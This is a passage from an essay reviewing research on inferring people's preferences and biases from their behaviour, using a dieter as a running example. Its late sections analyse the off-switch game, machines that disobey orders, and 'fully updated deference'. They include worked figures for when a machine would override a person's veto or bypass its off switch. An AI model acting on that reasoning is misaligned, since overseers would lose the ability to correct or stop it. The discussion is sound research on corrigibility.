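Armstrong's main answer to Kokotajlo was that an endorsed pair gives both a policy and a measure of how far each act falls short of what the person wants, in nearly every situation they might face. The degenerate pairs make this measure trivial, because the shortfall is always zero under the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step under the anti-greedy pair. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* generalizes this to the claim that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy.

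*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives a small example. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The seller describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour". Suppose the person bids 8 for the milk and 4 for the dark. They may value them at 8 and 4, or they may value them at 4 and 8, with "sweet" adding 4 to a bid and "sour" subtracting 4. Determining which explanation is true takes one more bit of information, which the bids don't contain.

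Armstrong compared the two kinds of pair to zipped files. One file unzips into a picture, which represents the policy, and a blank page. The other unzips into the same picture and a second, intricate one, which represents the record of biases. If both files are fully compressed, and the intricate picture isn't just a function of the first, the second file has to be larger.

Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If the endorsed pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, then anyone who has the shortest program for the policy needs little extra information to specify the biases, and the second file needn't be noticeably larger. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but said that the claim needed support and that the failure so far to find one is evidence against it.

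Kokotajlo seems to be right about the logic. Conjecture 9 is still unproven, and counting the biases as extra information assumes that they aren't a by-product of the shortest program. Measurement can't settle the matter either, since no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. But a designer who wanted to rely on simplicity would need a reason to think that the hypothesis is true, and Kokotajlo didn't offer one. He expected that better theories of the brain would explain behaviour by many components, and that a philosophical debate would follow about which of them a machine should serve and which it should correct.

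If Steven Byrnes's account of the brain is right, the shortest program for the dieter might well contain the innate reward function. Choosing the shortest program would then identify a real division in the brain, but not the endorsed pair, because the vow and the craving both come from that function.

Armstrong and Kokotajlo were also partly talking about different things. Kokotajlo meant the program that generates behaviour, while Armstrong said he was deliberately not looking inside it. Yet the poker game between Alice and Bob, from an appendix to the paper, depends on looking inside Alice's head. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one would just watch a real Alice in other situations, such as when she already knew Bob's hand, but they argue that people who interpret each other this way already make a huge number of normative assumptions. Still, an assumption about what the parts of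 a person's thinking represent may be easier to check than one about brevity, because scientists can examine brains.

### Charging for time

The greedy pair looks wasteful. To find the action with the highest reward it has to run π once for every available action, where π alone would run once. A *speed prior*, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones, might therefore exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures:

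length + log(running time), and length + running time

The indifferent pair survives both, because its planner ignores the reward function and takes no longer than π. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also survive if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then recognise code of the form "1 for whatever π does", run π once and return the answer.

Kokotajlo had a separate reason for wanting to penalise running time. The shortest program for his own behaviour might simulate a simple universe until its inhabitants happened to write out his policy, and then read it off. That program would take absurdly long to run, and nobody would call it an explanation of his behaviour. He thought a speed prior might work where penalising length alone fails, but Shah was hardly more optimistic about it than about length alone.

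Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex might not help either, because a pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest might meet that requirement.

### Demanding competence

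People are fairly good at getting what they want, and none of the measures so far uses this. One of Armstrong's readers suggested looking for a simple reward function that the person pursues effectively. Another proposed a prior that gives more probability to planners that collect more reward on average across randomly chosen reward functions, since evolution would favour them. This counts heavily against an indifferent planner, which behaves the same way whatever reward function it is given. But an optimal planner scores best of all, and it also returns π when given R_π. Unless the prior also penalises complicated reward functions, it leads back to the conclusion that the dieter never slips.

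*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes earlier work by Orseau and colleagues that does penalize complex goals, using a simplicity prior. Their method assumes that an agent usually acts well but sometimes acts at random. It then computes the probability that an observed system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device".

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from 2022, makes the trade-off explicit. It scores a person's competence by how rarely a random policy would do as well:

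competence = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well)

A candidate goal then gets weight 2^(competence − complexity of the goal). Suppose a dieter eats cake on eight evenings out of ten and fruit on two. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices. If the dieter wants cake, 56 of them do at least as well as the dieter's own, which gives a competence of 4.2 bits. If the dieter wants fruit, 1,013 do at least as well, and the competence is almost zero. The prior therefore distinguishes a goal from its negative, which brevity could not do reliably. The zero reward function also has zero competence, because every sequence does equally well under it.

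Only one sequence matches all ten choices, so R_π has the full 10 bits of competence. Naming the two evenings with fruit takes 5.5 bits, which leaves 4.5. Saying that there are exceptions at all takes a few bits more, which is enough to put the plain desire for cake ahead. *Finding Goals in the World Model* relies on lapses taking fewer bits to explain by lower competence than by a more complicated goal. Here the difference is only a few bits, though the proposal does expect that designers will have to tune the balance between the two terms on simple test agents.

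For this dieter, though, the competence prior leads to the same conclusion as noisy rationality, that the dieter prefers cake, and the vow has no effect on the result. A record of the whole week might narrow the gap between this explanation and a desire to be slim, since that desire would also explain the vow and the salad at lunch. Even so, someone who regularly fails at something will appear not to want it.

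Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, builds the trade-off into a definition. Let U be a utility function, which scores whole histories, and let ζ be a set of beliefs about the environment. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

complexity of π′ ≥ complexity of U + complexity of ζ + g

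The goal and the beliefs together must be at least g bits simpler than any behaviour that serves the goal equally well. For example, the goal of chess takes a few lines to state, while a program that plays it well and quickly is much longer. Kosoy's first version counted computing time and memory as well as length, because "the best policy for U" is a short description of something that may be very hard to compute. She later found a version that uses only length.

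The definition excludes R_π because describing it requires describing π, which makes g about zero. A commenter pointed out that describing R_π takes only a few more bits than describing π. Kosoy replied that this is still far too long, since the description of a real goal should be much shorter than that of the policy it explains.

She also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a nearly unique goal, in the sense that any two explanations of it would recommend almost equally good behaviour, and presented this as opposed to Armstrong's thesis. She has since said that she thinks her formal statement is false, though another version may work. She suspects that the goals of agents with limited intelligence are somewhat ambiguous, and that one could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by playing safe. But an arbitrary choice between cake and the diet could harm the dieter.

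The reader who suggested combining a simple reward with effective pursuit soon noticed another fault. The combination tends to pick out instrumental subgoals. People work hard and competently for money, and "have more money" is much simpler than a list of everything they want it for. The reader's example was that the machine might infer that people want to maximise entropy, the physical measure of disorder, because nearly everything they do increases it. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, both learned and hand-written reward functions often have the same fault, mixing what people want for itself with what they want as a means. A prior that favours brevity and success makes this mistake more likely, because good means are simple to state and useful for many ends.

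### What a predictive learner would find

*Finding Goals in the World Model* applies its prior to an agent similar to the brain-like one. The agent first trains a world-model only to predict observations. A separate program then searches the world-model for a particular person's policy and infers the goal that best balances simplicity and competence. The proposal lists several obstacles. The search may turn up chess programs, evolution or thermometers, which have simpler goals than people and may score higher on competence. A goal that has a short description in the world-model's terms may look bizarre to people. It is also unclear, even in principle, how to identify the separate programs running inside a neural network.

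A brain-like agent has no such program and relies on whatever its learning favours. Limited memory and time push any learner towards compact patterns, though the theorems don't strictly cover this case. An introduction to Armstrong's essay cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It suggests, but doesn't establish, that regularization, the usual way of keeping learned models simple, would fail too.

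The agent also does not need to produce a pair. Propositions 7 and 8 compare pairs with one another, but a predictor needs only the policy. Its most compact model of the dieter might be a few dozen regularities about bad days and a certain sister, none of which has to be a want or a mistake. *preferences as an instinctive stance* illustrates this with a superintelligent AI that has the world's video feeds and predicts human behaviour perfectly. The AI could still conclude, without being wrong, that people are fully rational.

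However, the dieter and the sister talk about wanting and slipping, and an agent that predicts what they say will probably learn how they use those words. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* allows that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a short reference to those concepts as its normative assumption. But the dieter may call Thursday's cake a lapse while the sister calls it an honest preference, and the agent will have learned to predict both of them.

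## Learning people's biases from tasks with known goals

When a chess player leaves the queen where a pawn can take it, we call the move a mistake because we know the player wants to win. After enough games, we could describe the player's typical mistakes in detail. Knowing the goal fixes the reward in the planner–reward pair, so we can infer the planner from the moves. Perhaps a helper could learn how the dieter makes mistakes in tasks with known goals, then use that knowledge to interpret the dieter's choices at the cake counter.

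### Writing the biases in by hand

An older approach relies on a designer to list the likely biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two of them, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so a person prefers $100 today. But 30 days before the first payment, the two sums are worth $3.44 and $3.23, so the same person prefers the $110. Someone who discounts like this makes plans and abandons them when a temptation is near.

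Their example is similar to our dieter. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. The program updates the probabilities of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise based on the route it observes. From Alice's route, it infers that, unless she moves very randomly, she values the café more than the donuts, because she headed for it, but not much more, because she gave in.

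In another test, the same person eats donuts twice and goes to the café once, by the long route. The program gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, while a model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who judged the same three walks, 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the true split may well be even.

Unlike noisy rationality, this model lets us infer that someone wants what they seldom choose, because its designers made the normative assumption that the discounting is an error and the undiscounted value is what the person wants.

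### Learning the planner from data

A list of biases can also omit the one that explains a person's behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A program that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

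Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues try to learn the planner itself. Theorem 1 makes this impossible without further assumptions, so they assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough, because a person who always minimised their reward would be just as consistent. Each of their two algorithms therefore adds another assumption.

The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows the reward function in some of the tasks:

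1. Hold the known rewards fixed, and adjust the planner until it reproduces the person's behaviour in those tasks.
2. Hold the planner fixed, and adjust the reward function in each remaining task until the planner reproduces the behaviour there.

The second algorithm knows no rewards, and assumes instead that the person is close to rational:

1. Simulate an optimal agent in random tasks, and train the planner to imitate it.
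2. Hold that planner fixed, and infer a first guess at the person's rewards.
3. Starting from this planner and these guesses, adjust both together to fit the person's behaviour.

Both algorithms need a planner that a computer can adjust in small steps. Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a neural network that imitates a standard way of planning on a map by repeatedly computing the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The network is differentiable, which means that training can calculate how a small change in the planner or the rewards would change the predicted moves, and use this to improve either one.

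Known rewards exclude the negated pair, because a planner that minimises reward would not fit people's behaviour in the tasks where the observer knows the reward. But they don't exclude a planner that maximises reward in those tasks and minimises it everywhere else. The method excludes that planner only by assuming that people plan alike in similar tasks and by penalising large network weights, so it still relies on a preference for simplicity.

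The "people" in the experiment were programs that walked around random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and any step could slip sideways. One program planned optimally. Two discounted hyperbolically, one like Alice and one like Beth. A myopic one considered only nearby rewards, an overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each of these six also had a version with random noise, for a total of twelve.

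Each algorithm received 8,000 policies, and the first also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward an optimal agent would collect using the inferred reward function, and how well each planner–reward pair predicted moves after the walls had changed.

| Source of the planner | Reward collected, average over all twelve | Reward collected, optimal walker | Moves predicted, optimal walker |
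|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| First algorithm | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Second algorithm | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Second algorithm without the rational start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact formula instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the network only approximates a planner, and for the optimal walker the exact formula did much better than either algorithm. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation hurts far more than learning the biases helps. Their figures support this for walkers without noise, but the exact formula collected only 8.7% for a noisily rational walker and did worse than both algorithms across all twelve walkers. Since real people are noisy, the results seem to favour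 learning the planner more than the paper concludes.

The bottom two rows matter most for a brain-like agent. Training without the rational start gave the best predictions but recovered almost nothing of what the walker wanted. The exact formula recovered nearly all of it, despite predicting only a quarter of the moves. (Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every accuracy score.) Theorem 1 allows for a badly wrong pair that fits the behaviour, and here ordinary training produced one. If a world-model learned only by correcting its predictions, nothing in its training would favour the pair in the bottom row.

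Shah and colleagues call the assumption that biases carry over between tasks very strong, because people probably use different shortcuts in different areas of life. Someone may plan a chess endgame well and a diet badly. The second algorithm assumes that people are nearly rational. Most of the simulated walkers were, which is probably why it sometimes beat the first algorithm without knowing any rewards. It is a poor assumption for a dieter who wants to be slim but orders cake on four evenings out of five. The algorithm would start by inferring that this person wants cake, and if that fits the behaviour, further training is unlikely to change that inference.

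### Mistaken beliefs

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), tried a similar idea on real people. They assumed that people choose nearly optimally given what they believe, but may be wrong about how the world responds to their actions. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. The program then searched for game physics under which the players' actions would be nearly optimal.

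The method needs more than one task because behavior at a single landing site can be trivially explained by supposing the player believes every button takes the craft straight to the flags. This explanation fails for several sites, since the same button can't take the craft straight to all of them.

The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The program used this to help them by working out where a player expected a button to take the craft, then firing whichever thruster would take it there. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

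This doesn't prove that the players held the belief the program inferred. Reddy and colleagues note that someone who understands the physics perfectly may still plan with a simplified version of it, and slow reactions might produce similar play. The help is useful in all these cases because the player wants to land. The researchers also tested a method that learns simulated users' rewards and beliefs together. It beat random behaviour but did much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known goals.

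### What economists fix in advance

Economists usually do the opposite and fix the planner in order to learn the rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, besides the anchor action, economists must normally settle beforehand the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. They usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that these beliefs match the true probabilities, but the Lunar Lander players would violate this assumption.

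Economists need these assumptions because behaviour supplies far fewer numbers than there are unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, but the discount factor, rewards and beliefs contain 321 unknowns by Rawat and Rust's formula. Fixing the discount factor removes only one unknown, and a wrong choice can distort all the rewards. Suppose an observer knows that cake gives the dieter 3 units of pleasure tonight, sees the dieter order it, and assumes that γ = 0.9. The observer will infer that tomorrow's regret is at most 3.3 units. If the dieter's true discount factor is 0.5, the regret could be as high as 6 units.

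When the reward is known, economists can estimate people's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the server's reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of servers' beliefs, economists can then infer from the choice of serve direction how servers think each direction affects their chances of winning.

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumption that the person is already close to optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* includes the case of a film viewer who is still finding out which genres they like. If the viewer's estimates converge on their true tastes, and they choose noisily with a known β, an observer can recover all the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the viewer chooses each genre. The viewer's early experiments matter less as choices accumulate. But the observer would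 mistake a lasting bias for a preference, for example by concluding that a dieter who still orders cake after twenty years has learned that they like it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers reward functions without a model of noise. Its method requires a declared limit on how much reward each observed person loses through poor choices, and it keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

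Suppose there are two candidate goals, one that values cake at 1 and fruit at 0, and one that swaps these values. A dieter who eats cake on eight evenings out of ten loses an average of 0.2 per evening if the goal is cake, and 0.8 if it is fruit. A limit of 0.3 on this loss rules out fruit, while a limit of 0.8 allows both goals. Suppose a friend has the same goal and a limit of 0.3, but eats fruit on nine evenings out of ten. The friend would lose 0.9 per evening if the goal were cake, so if the dieter's limit is 0.8, only fruit remains.

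Kim and colleagues prove that observing enough suitably varied people can narrow the candidates down to the right ones, even if none of these people is close to optimal. The proof requires that no declared limit on how far a person falls short of optimal is too low. But to declare a limit for the dieter, someone must already have an opinion about how badly the dieter fails to get what they want, which is a large part of what the observer was trying to find out.

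### Centaur

Prediction has advanced much faster than this. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. This further training adjusted the model only to predict the participants' responses.

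Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training. They scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual response, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from cognitive science. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

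Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. One changed the story from spaceships to magic carpets, and another added a third option to a familiar choice between two. So some regularities in how people choose carry over between similar tasks, as Shah and colleagues' first algorithm requires. We can't tell from experiments this similar whether anything carries over from a laboratory game to dieting.

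Yet Centaur returns only a policy, which it might produce without representing what the participants wanted. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur did best. The instructions for one task told participants to learn which kind of tree grows best in each of two gardens. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

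This evidence isn't decisive, because the remaining text still mentioned points won and lost, and a model might work out the goal from those. Liu and Ding also removed everything except the sequence of choices, and Centaur still won on two of the four tasks. It predicted better with the full text, so the stated goal may help it, but it can evidently predict many choices from patterns such as a tendency to repeat the last answer.

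Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, even data in which memories get stronger the longer people leave them unused. If so, its success is little evidence of which planner people have. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) finds that Centaur does much worse when it performs some tasks itself than when it predicts a real participant's next choice. In a card-sorting test, for example, it kept following outdated rules far more often than people do. A better model might fix that weakness, but even one that made exactly the same mistakes as people would still be only a policy.

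Psych-101 may be more useful here than Centaur. Many of its experiments have a stated goal, such as collecting points, so it resembles the data that the first algorithm needs, and it is larger than any dataset Shah and colleagues had. Using it this way requires assuming that participants wanted the points rather than to finish early.

### What prediction can guarantee in new situations

A helper that predicts what people will do without learning what they want may fail, because its help changes their circumstances and predictions that were good in the old circumstances may not hold in the new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can still be sure of after such a change. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets its assumptions. These assumptions favour the observer: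 the agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most utility, it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar environment, and the observer can see how much utility results.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an agent chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. A hospital then wants to use the agent for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. They construct two world-models that match on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the agent's past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

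They also derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one action. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. For the dieter, a helper can be fairly confident about the effect of closing the cake counter if it was often closed before. If the helper plans something that has never happened, such as removing every cake shop in the neighbourhood, even a perfect record of past behaviour may leave both outcomes open. The record would be even less informative if the dieter planned imperfectly.

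### How would a brain-like agent know the goal?

In all the work on known goals, somebody outside the learner supplied the goal. Shah and colleagues typed in the rewards, Reddy and colleagues set the landing sites, and the tennis researchers assumed that professionals want to win. A brain-like agent has nowhere to put this information, because the patterns in its world-model are unlabelled.

The agent could learn about goals from what people say, including the instructions they give each other. But to treat an instruction as a known goal, it has to assume that people adopt the goals others give them. Paying people to pursue a goal has a similar problem. Suppose a helper offers the dieter $50 for a week without cake, and the dieter eats cake on Thursday. This suggests weakness of will only if the dieter values the $50 more than the cake.

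We can be confident about some of people's goals. Hardly anyone wants to burn their hand, for example. But people also make few systematic mistakes about hot stoves. An agent that learned its planner from cases like this would conclude that people are nearly rational, and would then infer that a dieter who eats cake wants it. To learn about lapses, it would have to watch people when they are tempted, which is when it is hardest to know what they want.

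## An assistance game played with a learned human model

An assistance game gives a machine a reason to find out what a person wants, but the machine still needs a human model to interpret what the person does. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a human model on recordings of people, then trained an assistant to work with it. Real people found the assistant useful, so a learned human model can work in an assistance game, at least when the designers supply the rest of the game.

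### Building houses in Minecraft

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. A person and a machine move around the grid, placing and breaking blocks. The person can see a blueprint of a house, but the machine can't. Let d be the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current grid into that house. After every step, both players receive

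reward = d before their actions − d after their actions

so a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build the blueprint, and one of these made roughly the random errors that noisy rationality assumes. Three were trained to imitate recordings of five people, who played 18 sessions between them, half alone and half with an experienced player helping. The other three combined imitation with planning. They searched ahead for actions that earn reward, favouring those to which the imitation model gave high probability. The table gives the best version of each kind. Error is measured as in the tests of Centaur, here for people building alone, and lower is better.

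| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Pure imitation predicted people best and noisy rationality worst, but pure imitation's small mistakes accumulated, and it built much more slowly than people did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, which was nearly as accurate as pure imitation and built at about human speed. They weighted planning relative to imitation at the value that best balanced accuracy and speed. So designers still chose a number that works rather like β, although they had data to guide the choice.

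Training the assistant was harder. A standard learning method, PPO, produced an assistant that did almost nothing, probably because most of its early blocks were wrong and cost reward. AssistanceZero instead separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations:

1. From everything that has happened so far, a neural network predicts which block the blueprint has at each place, and what the person will do next.
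2. The search tries an action for the assistant, draws a reply from the predicted human actions, and works out the resulting grid.
3. It scores the result by the average reward over the predicted blueprints, then continues from there, returning most often to the sequences that score well.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the person's real actions and the real blueprint.

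With the chosen human model as its partner, the assistant built 26% of the house, and the simulated person needed 179 placements and breakages instead of 245. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to imitate first builders and then an expert helper, which resembles the early stages of training a chatbot. That assistant only reduced the count to 241.

Sixteen people then tested both assistants. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, people rated AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. For example, when it had built the walls one block too high and the person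 broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

### Who decided what a mistake is?

To remove the other blocks, the assistant has to interpret the broken block as a correction. This is a safe interpretation in the game because Laidlaw and colleagues defined the goal as a house and the reward as progress towards it, so any block that isn't in the blueprint is a mistake by definition. The people in the recordings had blueprints too, so the imitation model learned how people act when they have a given goal. During training, the network's guesses about each blueprint could be compared with the right answer. Like the tasks Shah and colleagues used, these tasks have known goals, so the human model could be trained without learning what counts as wanting something. If a participant had ignored the blueprint and built a tower because they liked towers, the reward would have counted any block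 that wasn't in the blueprint as an error.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way. Written task descriptions would provide the goals, one language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. This could work well for programming, where hidden tests can define success. But with the dieter, the judge would have to decide whether an evening with cake was a success, so its training would have to supply the normative assumption.

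The theory of assistance games starts from similar assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person and an assistant already share a reward function, and that the person acts on it by following a suitable algorithm. Under these assumptions, the paper gives the first efficient methods with which the two can provably learn to cooperate over many rounds. In the long run, the pair gets at least about 63% of the reward that the best joint policies would achieve, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

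### What does a veto show?

A machine that isn't given a model of how a person makes decisions has to learn both what the person wants and how often they make mistakes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a small game where both matter. A machine has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; announce the plan and wait, so that the person can switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

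If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person blocks the plan only when it would do harm. If the machine is also unsure whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is strictly better. But a machine that is certain of the plan's value should wait only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

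Suppose a good plan is worth +10 to the person and a bad one −20. A share q of the machine's plans is bad, and the person misjudges any plan with probability e. The average values are

acting at once = 10(1 − q) − 20q

deferring = 10(1 − q)(1 − e) − 20qe

because, if the machine defers, good plans go ahead when the person judges them correctly and bad plans go ahead when the person doesn't. Now suppose the machine observes that the person blocks 40% of its plans. All of these explanations fit:

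| Share of bad plans, q | Person's error rate, e | Acting at once | Deferring | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 6 | Defer |
| 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | Override |
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 4 | 4 | Either |

The same record of vetoes supports all three. In the first row the person is always right and the machine is often wrong, and in the second it's the other way round.

Asking about the same plan twice might help if errors are random, because someone with e = 0.4 will then contradict themselves on 48% of repeated plans, while someone with e = 0 never will. But errors are often systematic. A person who always underestimates how much they will regret eating the cake will give the same answers every time, and so will a person who has thought the matter through. Consistent answers don't even rule out the negated pair, q = 0.6 and e = 1, which describes someone who blocks every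 good plan and no bad ones. This person also vetoes 40% of plans.

### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders. At each step a person orders an action, and the machine uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants. It then takes the best action according to that estimate, which may not be the one the person ordered. If its human model is correct and the person sometimes errs, the best such machine does better on average than one that always obeys, which it can do only by sometimes disobeying.

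In the simulations, the machine became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders that were right. People who made more mistakes gained more from this in the end, although the machine took longer to learn what they wanted. Such a machine would be a great help to someone who really wants to keep to a diet but often slips.

All this assumes that the machine's model of the person is correct. Milli and colleagues consider two ways it might be wrong. A wrong β is harmless if the machine picks the preferences that best explain the orders, because it changes only the scale of those preferences. But the theoretically optimal machine weighs the orders against its prior beliefs, so a wrong β can change what it does.

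Leaving out a feature the person cares about is worse. Suppose the machine's model scores slices of cake only by size, with a single weight. The weight can make the largest or smallest slice best, but never the medium one. If the dieter wants some cake but not too much, and orders the medium slice, the machine will never bring it. In the simulations, machines with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than machines that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made machines more obedient and did no lasting harm.

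Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving machines models that are too rich rather than too simple, and adding a check. For a trial period, the machine obeys every order and tests whether its estimate of the person's preferences from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the estimate often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should keep obeying. The check can detect missing features, but a machine that mistakes the dieter's considered choices for lapses could pass it, because it can explain every order.

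### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because it can learn something about the plan from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note as an important limitation that the person at the switch is the machine's only source of information. If there are other sources, the machine may do better to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

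Suppose 40% of plans are bad and the person misjudges 10% of them. Deferring is worth 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4.6. A machine that has learned to recognise bad plans can carry out only the good ones and get 10 × 0.6 = 6. It no longer has a reason to wait, because it would learn nothing new about the plan from a veto. AI safety researchers call this the *problem of fully updated deference*, after the title of a page on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites.

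If the machine's judgement is good, this is the helpful disobedience that Milli and colleagues describe. The danger is that the machine has updated fully on a wrong human model. The person will then want to correct it, but the machine can already use that model to explain why they object.

The machine doesn't need to be certain for this to happen. Suppose it considers only the first two rows of the table, and gives the second a probability of p. A plan that the person has just blocked is worth −20 according to the first row and +10 according to the second, so its expected value is

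10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

The machine will override the veto if p is above 2/3. Since the two explanations predict vetoes equally often, the person can't lower p by blocking more plans at the same rate. A machine can therefore remain quite unsure what someone wants and still have no reason to obey their vetoes.

### How accurate must the human model be?

No human model will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result.

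The discouraging result is about tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any human model, any record of behaviour and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model but whose reward function is very far from the one an observer would infer. The squared distance between the two reward functions is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly those actions that the observer saw. Hong and colleagues reasonably point out that real people are unlikely to err in this way.

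The encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, whose strength is a number c:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

Under this condition, halving the error in the human model halves the bound. Roughly, the condition requires that if a growing reward has made an action less likely, further growth can't make it more likely again. This is plausible for a choice between chocolate and vanilla. But it would fail for a dieter who eats less cake when they moderately want to be slim, and more when they want it so badly that they starve themselves and then binge.

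Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the human model moved from near-optimal play towards how people actually played, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. This is good evidence that better human models improve reward inference in tasks of this kind, where the only unknown was the position of the landing pad.

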